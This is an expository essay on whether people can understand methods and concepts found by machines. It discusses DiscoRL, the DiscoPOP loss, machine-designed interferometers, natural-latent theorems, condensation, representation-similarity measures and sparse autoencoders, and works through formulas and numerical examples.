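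In another of Luo's experiments, Disco103 adapted to a change better than DQN only when DQN was relearning from a much larger store of past experience. Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training and measured performance after the switch. Disco103 initially scored 0.516 higher than DQN, whose larger store included a great deal of experience from before the switch. When Luo gave the two methods stores of the same size, DQN scored 0.090 higher. Someone who had seen only the first comparison could have argued convincingly, but wrongly, that the search had found a rule that is especially good at adapting.

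Oh and colleagues' search used agents that learned alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, gave a Disco103 agent a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, training raised the pair's score by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The apparent progress had come from the partner, or from habits that worked only for that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard method for training teams, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

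Both of these 2026 studies are preprints and use small environments, but they revealed more about the rule's limits than the account of its predictions could. Someone who knew only that the predictions track large rewards would have had no reason to expect that resetting the memory would matter for small rewards in Catch but not in Breakout.

People also designed the framework for the search. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already used a search to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) argues that because people define the space of possible rules, "truly divergent conceptions of reinforcement learning are effectively ruled out". He also notes that the meta-gradient makes a series of small improvements, with no flash of insight or wide exploration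 of ideas. Lehman seems right about the overall form of the rule, but many small improvements can still produce a network that nobody can interpret, even within a familiar framework.

### DiscoPOP, a formula that starts by pushing the wrong way

Researchers can also search for methods written as computer code. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) looked for a better way to train language models on human preferences. Such training uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the one a person preferred. A loss function turns the model's performance on each pair into a number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Lu and colleagues asked a language model to write a loss function, measured how well it worked, gave the model the result and asked for another.

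They called the best one DiscoPOP. As *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, the search replaced a single function inside an existing human framework. The function depends on how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer:

ρ = log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π(y) is the probability the model now assigns to an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability it assigned before training. ρ starts at 0 for every pair and becomes positive as the model shifts towards the preferred answer.

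The standard loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a scaling constant. It falls steadily as ρ rises, so training always pushes towards the preferred answer. DiscoPOP blends this with an exponential loss:

loss = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w · e^(−βρ)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/τ))

The weight w moves from 0 to 1 as ρ rises, and the constant τ sets how abruptly it moves. With β and τ both at 0.05, the two losses compare as follows:

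| ρ | w | Logistic loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.576 | 0.777 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

As ρ increases, DiscoPOP's loss falls, rises between about −2.4 and 1.4, and then falls again. Training reduces the loss, so where the loss is rising, training pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Every pair starts in that range, at ρ = 0, so each pair taken alone initially pushes the model the wrong way. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that DiscoPOP achieved state-of-the-art results and transferred to tasks not used in the search.

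They suggest that the odd stretch might act as a sort of curriculum or add useful randomness. Neither idea covers which pairs would benefit or when the reversal would start to do harm.

The formula does at least show where the reversal comes from. At ρ = 0, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is about 0.69, so shifting weight from the logistic to the exponential raises the total. If the shift is abrupt enough, this outweighs the fall in the two losses themselves. The slope of the blend at that point, measured against βρ, is

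(1 − ln 2)/(4τ) − 3/4

which is positive whenever τ is below about 0.10. An engineer who distrusted the reversal could set τ to 0.12, which removes it, and check whether the trained model got worse. The value 0.05 is as unexplained as the preferred uncertainty in Overlap Density, but anyone with a pencil can work out what it does. Nobody can do the same for a weight in DiscoRL's meta-network.

### Detectors that no physicist would have drawn

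Physicists have had to explain hardware designs produced by a machine. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. To look for them, detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms and compare the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues used a program to search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. The program simulates an arrangement, calculates how sensitive it would be, and adjusts it to make it more sensitive.

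*Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that the early designs were so messy that the physicists had to find ways to tidy them before they could interpret them. They took months to work out what one design was doing. The design sent the light around an extra ring, three kilometres long, between the main instrument and the point where the light is measured. The team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise through a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

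Existing but little-known physics could therefore explain the strange design. Unlike DiscoRL's analysts, the physicists also knew what each component, here a mirror, does on its own, and they had a trusted theory of how light behaves as it passes through all of them together. There is no comparable theory of how 600 unnamed predictions affect an agent's learning.

### Why some explanations get further than others

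A machine-found method is much easier to explain when it is a formula than when it is a set of network weights. A person can read DiscoPOP's formula and deduce some of its behaviour before running it, but has to infer the behaviour of network weights from experiments. People can sometimes turn weights into a formula. Luo describes an earlier project in which researchers studied a learned function and wrote a new reinforcement-learning rule based on it. That rule has no memory, so it is far easier to write down than DiscoRL, whose response to an experience depends on everything that came before. Researchers have also extracted chess concepts from the network of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

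A method's size also affects how well people can explain it, though less simply. Asystemoffields counts 754,778 parameters in *disco-103*, a version of the rule for a different programming framework. That is far fewer than a modern language model has, but far too many for a person to read and understand. DiscoPOP has two constants, and people can describe its shape exactly, but they don't know why that shape helps.

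Researchers also need to be able to experiment. DeepMind released Disco103 publicly, and Luo's test of rewards and memory alone took 1,008 training runs, which was feasible because the agents and games were small. Few groups could repeat the original search to learn why it favoured this rule over others. Gaspard ran a miniature version from random weights, using about 616 hours of processor time, and obtained a rule that beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested but trailed DQN on most of them. Experiments on an alignment technique may take just as little computing, as long as the models are small and harmless.

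These cases differ in every factor at once, so they can't show how much each one matters. A fair test would produce two methods for the same problem, one as code and one as weights, then ask people to predict where each would fail. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there had been a "severe lack of comparison" even between the ways of searching for methods.

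The published cases probably also make explanation look easier than it is. Researchers are more likely to publish when they find something like momentum or a forgotten theorem in a machine-found method than when they study it for months and understand nothing. DiscoRL is a partial exception, since its scores would have justified publication whatever the analysis found, and its explanation is among the least complete. To estimate how often people succeed, someone would have to choose a set of machine-found methods before anyone had tried to explain them, then report the result of every attempt.

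## The argument that different minds arrive at the same concepts

Learned optimisers rediscovered momentum and clipping, while most of DiscoRL's 600 predictions still have no agreed meaning. These few cases can't show which outcome is more common, so we also need a general reason to expect that different minds will, or won't, arrive at the same concepts. Philosophers have long argued about this, and since about 2020 a few alignment researchers have tried to answer part of the question with mathematics.

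### Quine and Davidson on translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two people could agree about every possible observation and still hold different theories of the world. In a 1975 paper, he began with cases where the theories differ only in wording. If somebody swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new edition appears to contradict the old one, but anyone who spots the swap can undo it.

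He also used an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. One physicist believes that space is infinite and that objects keep their size as they move. Another believes that space is a finite ball in which everything, including rulers, shrinks as it moves away from the centre, so nobody ever reaches the edge. No measurement could show which of them is right, but they could translate each other's claims by working out what each means by "length". Quine believed that our full theory of the world has rivals that fit all the same observations, and that we would find no such translation for some of them, though he had no example of such a rival.

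Quine's problem also applies to AI models. Two networks could give identical answers to every question while sorting the cases differently internally, so someone who can predict what a model will do hasn't necessarily learned its concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem and ask what extra conditions would guarantee a translation.

Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. To treat somebody's noises as speech, we have to match them with things the person might believe or want, and doing that is already translating. If we could match none of them, we would have no grounds for calling the noises a language.

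Davidson also considered partial failures. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and the friend, whose eyesight is good, calls it a yawl. (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) You would probably conclude that your friend uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you both agree that a boat with two masts is going past. Davidson thought we can recognize a difference in concepts only against a much larger background of agreement.

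Agents that learned from human text and write their reports in English were never very likely to be totally incomprehensible. Local gaps in understanding, such as Overlap Density's unexplained preference for 89 per cent confidence, are a more realistic worry, and Davidson's argument leaves room for them.

The argument also puts no limit on how long a translation may be, so it doesn't exclude concepts whose translations are too long to grasp. Thomas Nagel made a related objection in 1986. He imagined people whose minds stop developing at the age of nine. They could never understand general relativity, yet one of them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there are no concepts they can't translate.

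### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Davidson argued from what it takes to interpret a speaker, whereas John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues from what the physical world is like. Wentworth began publishing on the subject around 2020 and in 2021 announced a project to test his idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. The *Natural Abstraction* page on LessWrong, the forum where he publishes, gives his original wording. He claims that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. He also claims that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

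*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise drowns out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. A dog or a robot vacuum cleaner would need much the same information, for different purposes. Wentworth adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work at all.

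Chan and colleagues break the idea that minds share abstractions into four claims:

- Minds ignore most of the available information and keep parts of the same small remainder.
- The concepts in that remainder are mostly distinct from one another. A gear's speed of rotation and its temperature are both natural concepts, but seven parts speed to three parts temperature is not.
- Any general-purpose mind can learn any of these concepts. Someone who has never seen snow will pick up the idea after a few snowfalls.
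- People and machine-learning models are both minds of this kind.

The claim about learning matters most for AI-invented ideas. Chan and colleagues write that if it is true, the abstractions of future AI systems should not be "fundamentally alien" to us. They add that a larger system might track things in more detail than a human brain can handle. So the hypothesis would rule out inexpressible concepts, at least among the natural ones, but not concepts too long for us to grasp.

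Some everyday evidence supports the hypothesis. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that this would be impossible unless the child had narrowed down what a word could mean before hearing it. Researchers have also measured similarities between the internal representations of separately trained networks. Chan and colleagues find such evidence more persuasive than Wentworth's theorems. When they wrote, none of the theorems showed that evolution or training would lead different minds to the same abstractions.

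### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

The 2025 theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same environment. Both look at two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Alice wants to know whether anyone could work out her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The theorem has three conditions.

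Alice and Bob agree on the observables if they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.

P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

Mediation means that the latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice's latent and Bob's must both satisfy this condition.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

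Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. Only Alice's latent has to satisfy it.

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's (Λ_A = g(Λ_B) for some g).

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. If a container of gas has settled down, a thermometer in any chunk of it gives practically the same reading, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict anything more about a distant chunk, which is mediation. An alien physicist might have no word for temperature, but if she could fully explain why distant chunks of gas resemble each other, she would have some quantity from which we could compute it.

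Suppose Bob's latent has a value b that is compatible with two temperatures, 20 and 30 degrees. Mediation means that the chunks vary independently once b is fixed, so sometimes one chunk would be at 20 degrees and the other at 30. Redundancy means that this never happens, so b must determine the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that redundancy is necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself, the complete record of the first part, as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already has all of X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. A concept that fails this condition may still be translatable for some Bobs, but at least one possible Bob can't recover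 it.

If only one of the two concepts is natural, translation is guaranteed in only one direction. When the machine's concept is the natural one, people who can fully explain the same connection have the information they need to compute it. When the human concept is the natural one, the machine's concept contains it, possibly along with a great deal that people can't derive from their own concept. If both are natural, each is a function of the other.

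Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so the theorem also covers errors:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after learning Bob's, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. On the right, ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of explaining the whole connection, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only one of the parts.

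This answers two of Chan and colleagues' complaints from 2023, that the results applied only in infinite limits and that some of the proofs were only sketched. There is still no proof that minds will learn natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a mind with limited capacity has reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that can be read off every part, which makes it useful to a mind whose inputs are sometimes missing or wrong.

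### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose Alice has a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. She draws a coin and flips it in two batches. Her latent is the kind of coin she drew. Before any flips, her uncertainty about it is 1 bit.

Mediation holds exactly, since for someone who knows the kind of coin, one batch is no help in predicting the other. Redundancy holds only approximately. If each batch is a single flip and the first comes up heads, the coin is 90 per cent likely to be the heads-heavy kind. The remaining uncertainty is

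−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

With three flips per batch, all three come up the same 73 per cent of the time, which leaves only 0.015 bits. The other 27 per cent of the time they split two to one. A head and a tail cancel out, so a split leaves the same 0.469 bits as a single flip. The average is

0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits

| Flips per batch | Chance of guessing the wrong kind of coin from one batch | Uncertainty left after one batch (bits) | Most that could remain given Bob's latent (bits) |
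|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.043 | 0.086 |

The last column shows the theorem's limit for any latent of Bob's that mediates exactly. This limit is twice the uncertainty left after one batch. With one flip per batch, it is almost the full bit of uncertainty that Alice started with, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With five flips, it is less than a tenth of a bit. The concept "which coin" is the same in every row, but it can be translated more reliably when each batch has more flips, because the extra flips repeat the evidence for it.

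For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts, because one roll gives very little information about how the die is loaded.

Their own coin calculation also shows that a rough concept can be easier to share than a precise one. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. No finite number of flips reveals the exact chance. It is much easier to infer from one batch whether the other came up mostly heads, because the majorities differ only when the coin is close to fair. Seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, and the limit for translation is about 0.12 bits.

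### Condensation

A single latent connecting two parts of the world is an oversimplified model of a mind, since people have many concepts, some of which build on others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of latents. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text the clerk fetches.

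Suppose the desk answers questions about fluids and about animal populations. The fluids material takes 40 pages and the populations material takes 30, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations. These page counts are invented, but they show why some ways of dividing up the information are better than others:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids | Pages fetched for populations | Pages fetched for both |
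|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the shared maths | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Three notebooks, one of them for the shared maths | 60 | 50 | 90 |

The three-notebook arrangement requires the least reading, or ties for the least, whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary data compression would minimise only the total size, even if the clerk had to unpack everything to answer one question. Condensation favours dividing the information according to which questions need it, so the shared maths becomes a separate unit, which is roughly what a concept is.

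Eisenstat proved that two people who both organise the same material nearly as well as possible will have nearly equivalent latents. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that the match is between bundles, each made up of a latent and all the more general latents it relies on. For example, your notebooks on fluids and differential equations together will match my two, even if our notebooks on fluids differ. The paper also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

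The conditions are still strict. In a perfect condensation, a single observation must be enough to work out every latent that contributes to it. In Gillen and Chiang's example of points scattered in four clusters, any one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) works through an example using sums of dice rolls and says he would like less artificial examples.

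He also discusses a picture of a tree. One latent might describe the rough shape of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is much smaller than the tree, the two are easy to keep apart. When the scales are close together, two observers may divide the scene at different places, and each concept in one mind then corresponds to a small group of concepts in the other rather than to a single concept. This weaker agreement would still be useful, because people could express a machine's concept with a phrase even if no single word of theirs matched it.

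*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts can be identified from data without assuming what form they take, as long as the classes of data are diverse enough. If only some of the data is that diverse, some of the concepts can still be identified.

### Where AI-invented techniques meet the conditions

EM Posterior, a technique from Anthropic's spring experiment, fits the theory surprisingly well. The correct label is the latent, and the teacher's label and the strong model's own reading are the two parts. The method assumes that the teacher and the strong model make errors independently, which is the mediation condition. It also needs both to be informative, which is a loose form of redundancy.

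Each of the method's two predictable weaknesses is a failure of one of these conditions. A bias that the teacher and the strong model share violates mediation, and an uninformative reading from the strong model violates redundancy. People can follow EM Posterior because it is built around "the correct label", a concept they already had.

Even here the guarantee is weak for any single example, especially when the teacher is often wrong, which is the case weak-to-strong supervision is meant for. With two equally common labels, a teacher who is right 90 per cent of the time is mathematically the same as one flip of Alice's coin and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A teacher who is right 60 per cent of the time leaves 0.971 bits, hardly better than the 1 bit left by knowing nothing.

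Overlap Density is harder to fit into the theory. It isn't obvious which two parts of the world the preference for 89 per cent confidence would connect, or whether it would appear in both.

### When the machine predicts better than people do

Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories start by assuming that the agents agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. A superhuman researcher would be valuable largely because its predictions differ from ours.

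Suppose Bob thinks that every coin is fair. In his model the two batches are independent, so he needs no latent to connect them, and "which coin" can't be a function of a latent he doesn't have. With one flip per batch, Alice expects the two flips to match 82 per cent of the time and Bob expects 50 per cent. The agreement condition fails, so the guarantee no longer holds. An AAR might similarly expect two kinds of training run to succeed or fail together when people see no connection between them.

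Defenders of the theorem can reasonably reply that Bob can learn. After watching a few dozen pairs of flips, he would notice that they match too often, and he would then need a concept to explain it. The theorem also requires agreement only about the two parts in question, so people wouldn't have to match all of a machine's predictions. This suggests that people should first learn to predict the experimental results that an AAR's technique depends on, and only then try to translate the concept behind it.

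But people could also restore agreement by copying the machine's predictions into a table. They would then resemble the lazy Bob who keeps a complete record of X₁. If the machine's concept is natural, it is a function of that record. Under the theorem, this is a successful translation, even though the people with the table don't understand the concept.

### A translation that nobody can compute

Chan and colleagues object that all of these results are about information and don't account for how a mind stores it. Their example is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Alice's concept is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob's is their product, a 600-digit number, the two concepts are perfectly translatable by the theorem's standard. Each is a function of the other, because a product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors. Alice can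 calculate Bob's number instantly, but no known method would let Bob recover Alice's primes on an ordinary computer.

Wentworth accepted this objection and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve it, since the function g can be arbitrarily complicated. Condensation doesn't either, because Demski's clerks can do unlimited calculation and the score counts only the text they fetch. A later reviewer of Chan and colleagues' article made the related point that a theory about what all minds learn should consider how much data and computing power the learning requires.

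A trained network's concepts are probably less thoroughly hidden than they would be by a cipher, since the network has to use them to produce an answer. This gives some hope for ordinary cases, but it isn't a proof. Even when the function is simple, someone has to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to do the hard work of discovering which words go with which latents.

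This gap matters most for concepts too long for a person to grasp. If the function g is a list of fifty thousand weights, the translation exists and a computer could apply it, but no person could use it to judge a new case.

### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both variables every time, and the variables are otherwise unrelated. The heights of a mother and her adult daughter don't meet this standard. Shared genes explain much of the connection between the heights, but nobody can determine a person's genes from her height.

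Whether a natural latent exists can also depend on how someone divides the system into parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If the parts are the two particles, the side is redundant information, because you can tell it from either particle. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead. You can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

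Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat separate regions of space and time as the parts, and it would be odd to mix distant regions together. That seems fair for gases and gears, but one of the reviewers answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable quantity to use and doesn't belong to any one region.

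The reply helps less with a training technique, which has no obvious location. Its parts could be two halves of a dataset, two datasets, two models or two runs of the same model, and a concept might be redundant across one of these divisions but not another. Chan and colleagues raise a related doubt about "agency", "optimizer" and "modularity", which alignment researchers often discuss. These look more like mathematical concepts than like trees or cats, and the existing theory doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts. Chan and colleagues accept that a mathematical concept may become a natural concept if the world contains enough examples of it, as might happen with the Fibonacci sequence, which appears often in nature.

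Momentum may have become natural in this way, since engineers and learned optimisers both arrived at it. Other techniques may depend on something that exists in only one place, as some methods from the spring experiment seem to. If a concept describes a quirk of one small Qwen model, another model's behaviour gives no evidence of it. The natural abstraction hypothesis then gives no reason to expect people to have the concept or to pick it up easily.

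Researchers could partly check for this by repeating the search for the best target in Overlap Density with several different teachers and datasets, without telling the agents the original value. If the searches kept arriving at about 89 per cent confidence, the number would probably reflect something the settings have in common, and looking for a human explanation would be worth the effort. If the best value varied between settings, there might be nothing general to explain. The searches would test redundancy but not mediation, so they couldn't show that the target captures everything the settings share.

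### Different questions, different concepts

Even when a machine and a person study the same system, they may want to know different things about it. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, argues that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions somebody uses it to answer. For example, a physicist can ignore friction when calculating how fast a block will slide down an icy slope, but not when calculating how warm the block will get.

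Millidge measures how badly an abstraction "leaks", meaning how far it leads to wrong answers:

leak = Σ p(Q) · D[Q(system), Q(best guess from the abstraction)]

Here Q is a question, p(Q) is the question's weight, and D is the distance between the true answer and the answer someone would give knowing only the abstraction. The best guess assumes nothing beyond what the abstraction specifies. Changing the weights can change which abstraction is best.

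Millidge also expects some abstractions to be useful for many questions, because random processes tend to destroy most details and preserve a few. This is close to Wentworth's view and is plausible for a gas, but it is less clear for alignment research, where the agents and the people start with very different weights on the questions. An AAR in the spring experiment had to identify which examples would raise its PGR. The people who might use its method also need to know when it will stop working. A concept could have almost no leak for the agent's purposes and still omit the facts about the method's limits that people most need.

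## Features inside models that people have not been able to name

The theorems about natural latents do not establish whether real networks learn the same concepts, so researchers have also compared trained networks directly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one is trained on text and another on images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Under this hypothesis, text and images are like the shadows, and capable networks are all approaching one statistical model of the reality behind them.

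If different networks learned similar concepts, that would help anyone translating a machine's concept, because the concept would be less likely to be a quirk of one model. But some measurements exaggerated the similarity. The measurements also compare networks only with one another, so they can't show whether people share the concepts.

### Measuring how similar two networks are

Researchers can compare two networks' internal activity by checking whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. For example, they show a vision model 1,024 photographs and a language model the captions, then check whether photographs that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. They can't compare the activity number by number, because the two networks' lists of numbers may have different lengths, and the third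 number in one list doesn't correspond to the third in the other.

A global measure looks at every pair of items. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one network's activity, with a row for each item and a column for each number, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same table for the other network. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score is 1 if every pair of items is equally similar in both networks, apart from a difference in overall scale.

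A local measure looks only at each item's closest neighbours. Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the k items closest to each item in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists:

mKNN = average over all items of (shared neighbours / k)

If a photograph of a beagle and its caption share six of their ten nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.6. The score does not measure how far away the neighbours are or how the distant items are arranged.

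Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that global scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each list. If both networks contained only random noise, CKA would be roughly d/(d + n), where d is the width and n is the number of items. The chance score for mKNN is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the scores for pure noise would be:

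| Width of both networks | CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activity is less evenly spread than noise, so its chance scores are lower, but they still rise with width. Depth adds to the problem because researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 40 give 960 pairs, and the highest of 960 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

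To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this 200 times and found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

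The comparison covered 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Video models showed the same pattern, though only the larger ones showed a clear rise in local agreement.

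Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic claim, since two networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours. Networks can share neighbours but differ in overall arrangement, just as two librarians working separately might both keep the cookbooks together, but one shelves them beside chemistry and the other beside travel.

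The evidence for agreement may be less reassuring for AI-invented ideas than for everyday concepts. An idea that connects two distant subjects depends on how those subjects are arranged relative to each other, and the evidence is weakest for agreement on that arrangement.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further step of inferring a single shared reality from similar activity, partly because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets, so its behaviour doesn't settle whether it detects "fly" or "fly or pellet". Two networks may likewise place beagles near terriers because both are dogs, or because photographs of both tend to contain grass, and the similarity score would be the same either way.

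### Patterns that networks share and people can't see

Two networks can share a feature that people have no name for, and image classifiers provided an early example. Researchers had known since 2013 that changing a photograph of a dog too slightly for anyone to notice could make a classifier call it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the classifier was responding to patterns that do help to identify cats, not malfunctioning as many had thought.

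They called a feature useful if it goes with the correct label on average. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, and a feature f that gives a number for each image x, this means that

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where y is the correct label and E is the average over images. A feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust.

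To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each training photograph. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier gave it that class, then used the class as its label. To a person, the photographs looked normal but randomly labelled. A new network trained only on these photographs got about 63 per cent right on a standard test set of unaltered, correctly labelled photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Since the visible content of the training photographs did not predict their labels, the network must have learned from the invisible alterations.

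This also helps explain why several separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered photograph. The networks have learned some of the same non-robust features, even though these features are not human concepts.

Although anyone can print out the altered pixels, and engineers know that tiny changes to an image can reverse non-robust features, nobody can look at a new photograph and apply these features by eye. This makes them good candidates for concepts too long for people to grasp, but it gives no reason to think they are inexpressible.

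### How sparse autoencoders find features

Ilyas and colleagues inferred their features from how classifiers behaved, but researchers who study language models usually look inside the network. This is difficult because a network can store more features than it has numbers to store them in, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

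Suppose a network has to represent three features in a layer that contains only two numbers. It could encode "French" as (1, 0), "cooking" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "sport" as (−0.5, −0.87). A text on French cooking would produce the sum of the first two, (0.5, 0.87). This works as long as few features are active at once. If all three were active, they would cancel out and leave (0, 0).

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the sums. It is a small network that learns a set of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, usually far more of them than there are numbers in the layer. It then rebuilds each list of activity, a, from a few of them:

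a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each z is the strength of one feature. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The training does not specify what any feature should mean.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that this kind of training can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every contract in the data is in formal English, the training may produce a single feature for both "contract" and "formal English".

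People or language models then write the labels by reading the passages on which a feature is strongest and looking for what those passages have in common. To score a label such as "names of rivers", researchers can give it to a second model, have that model predict how strong the feature will be on each word of some new passages, and compare the predictions with the real values. Like the standard for translation, this involves applying the label to new cases, but a machine does it instead of a person.

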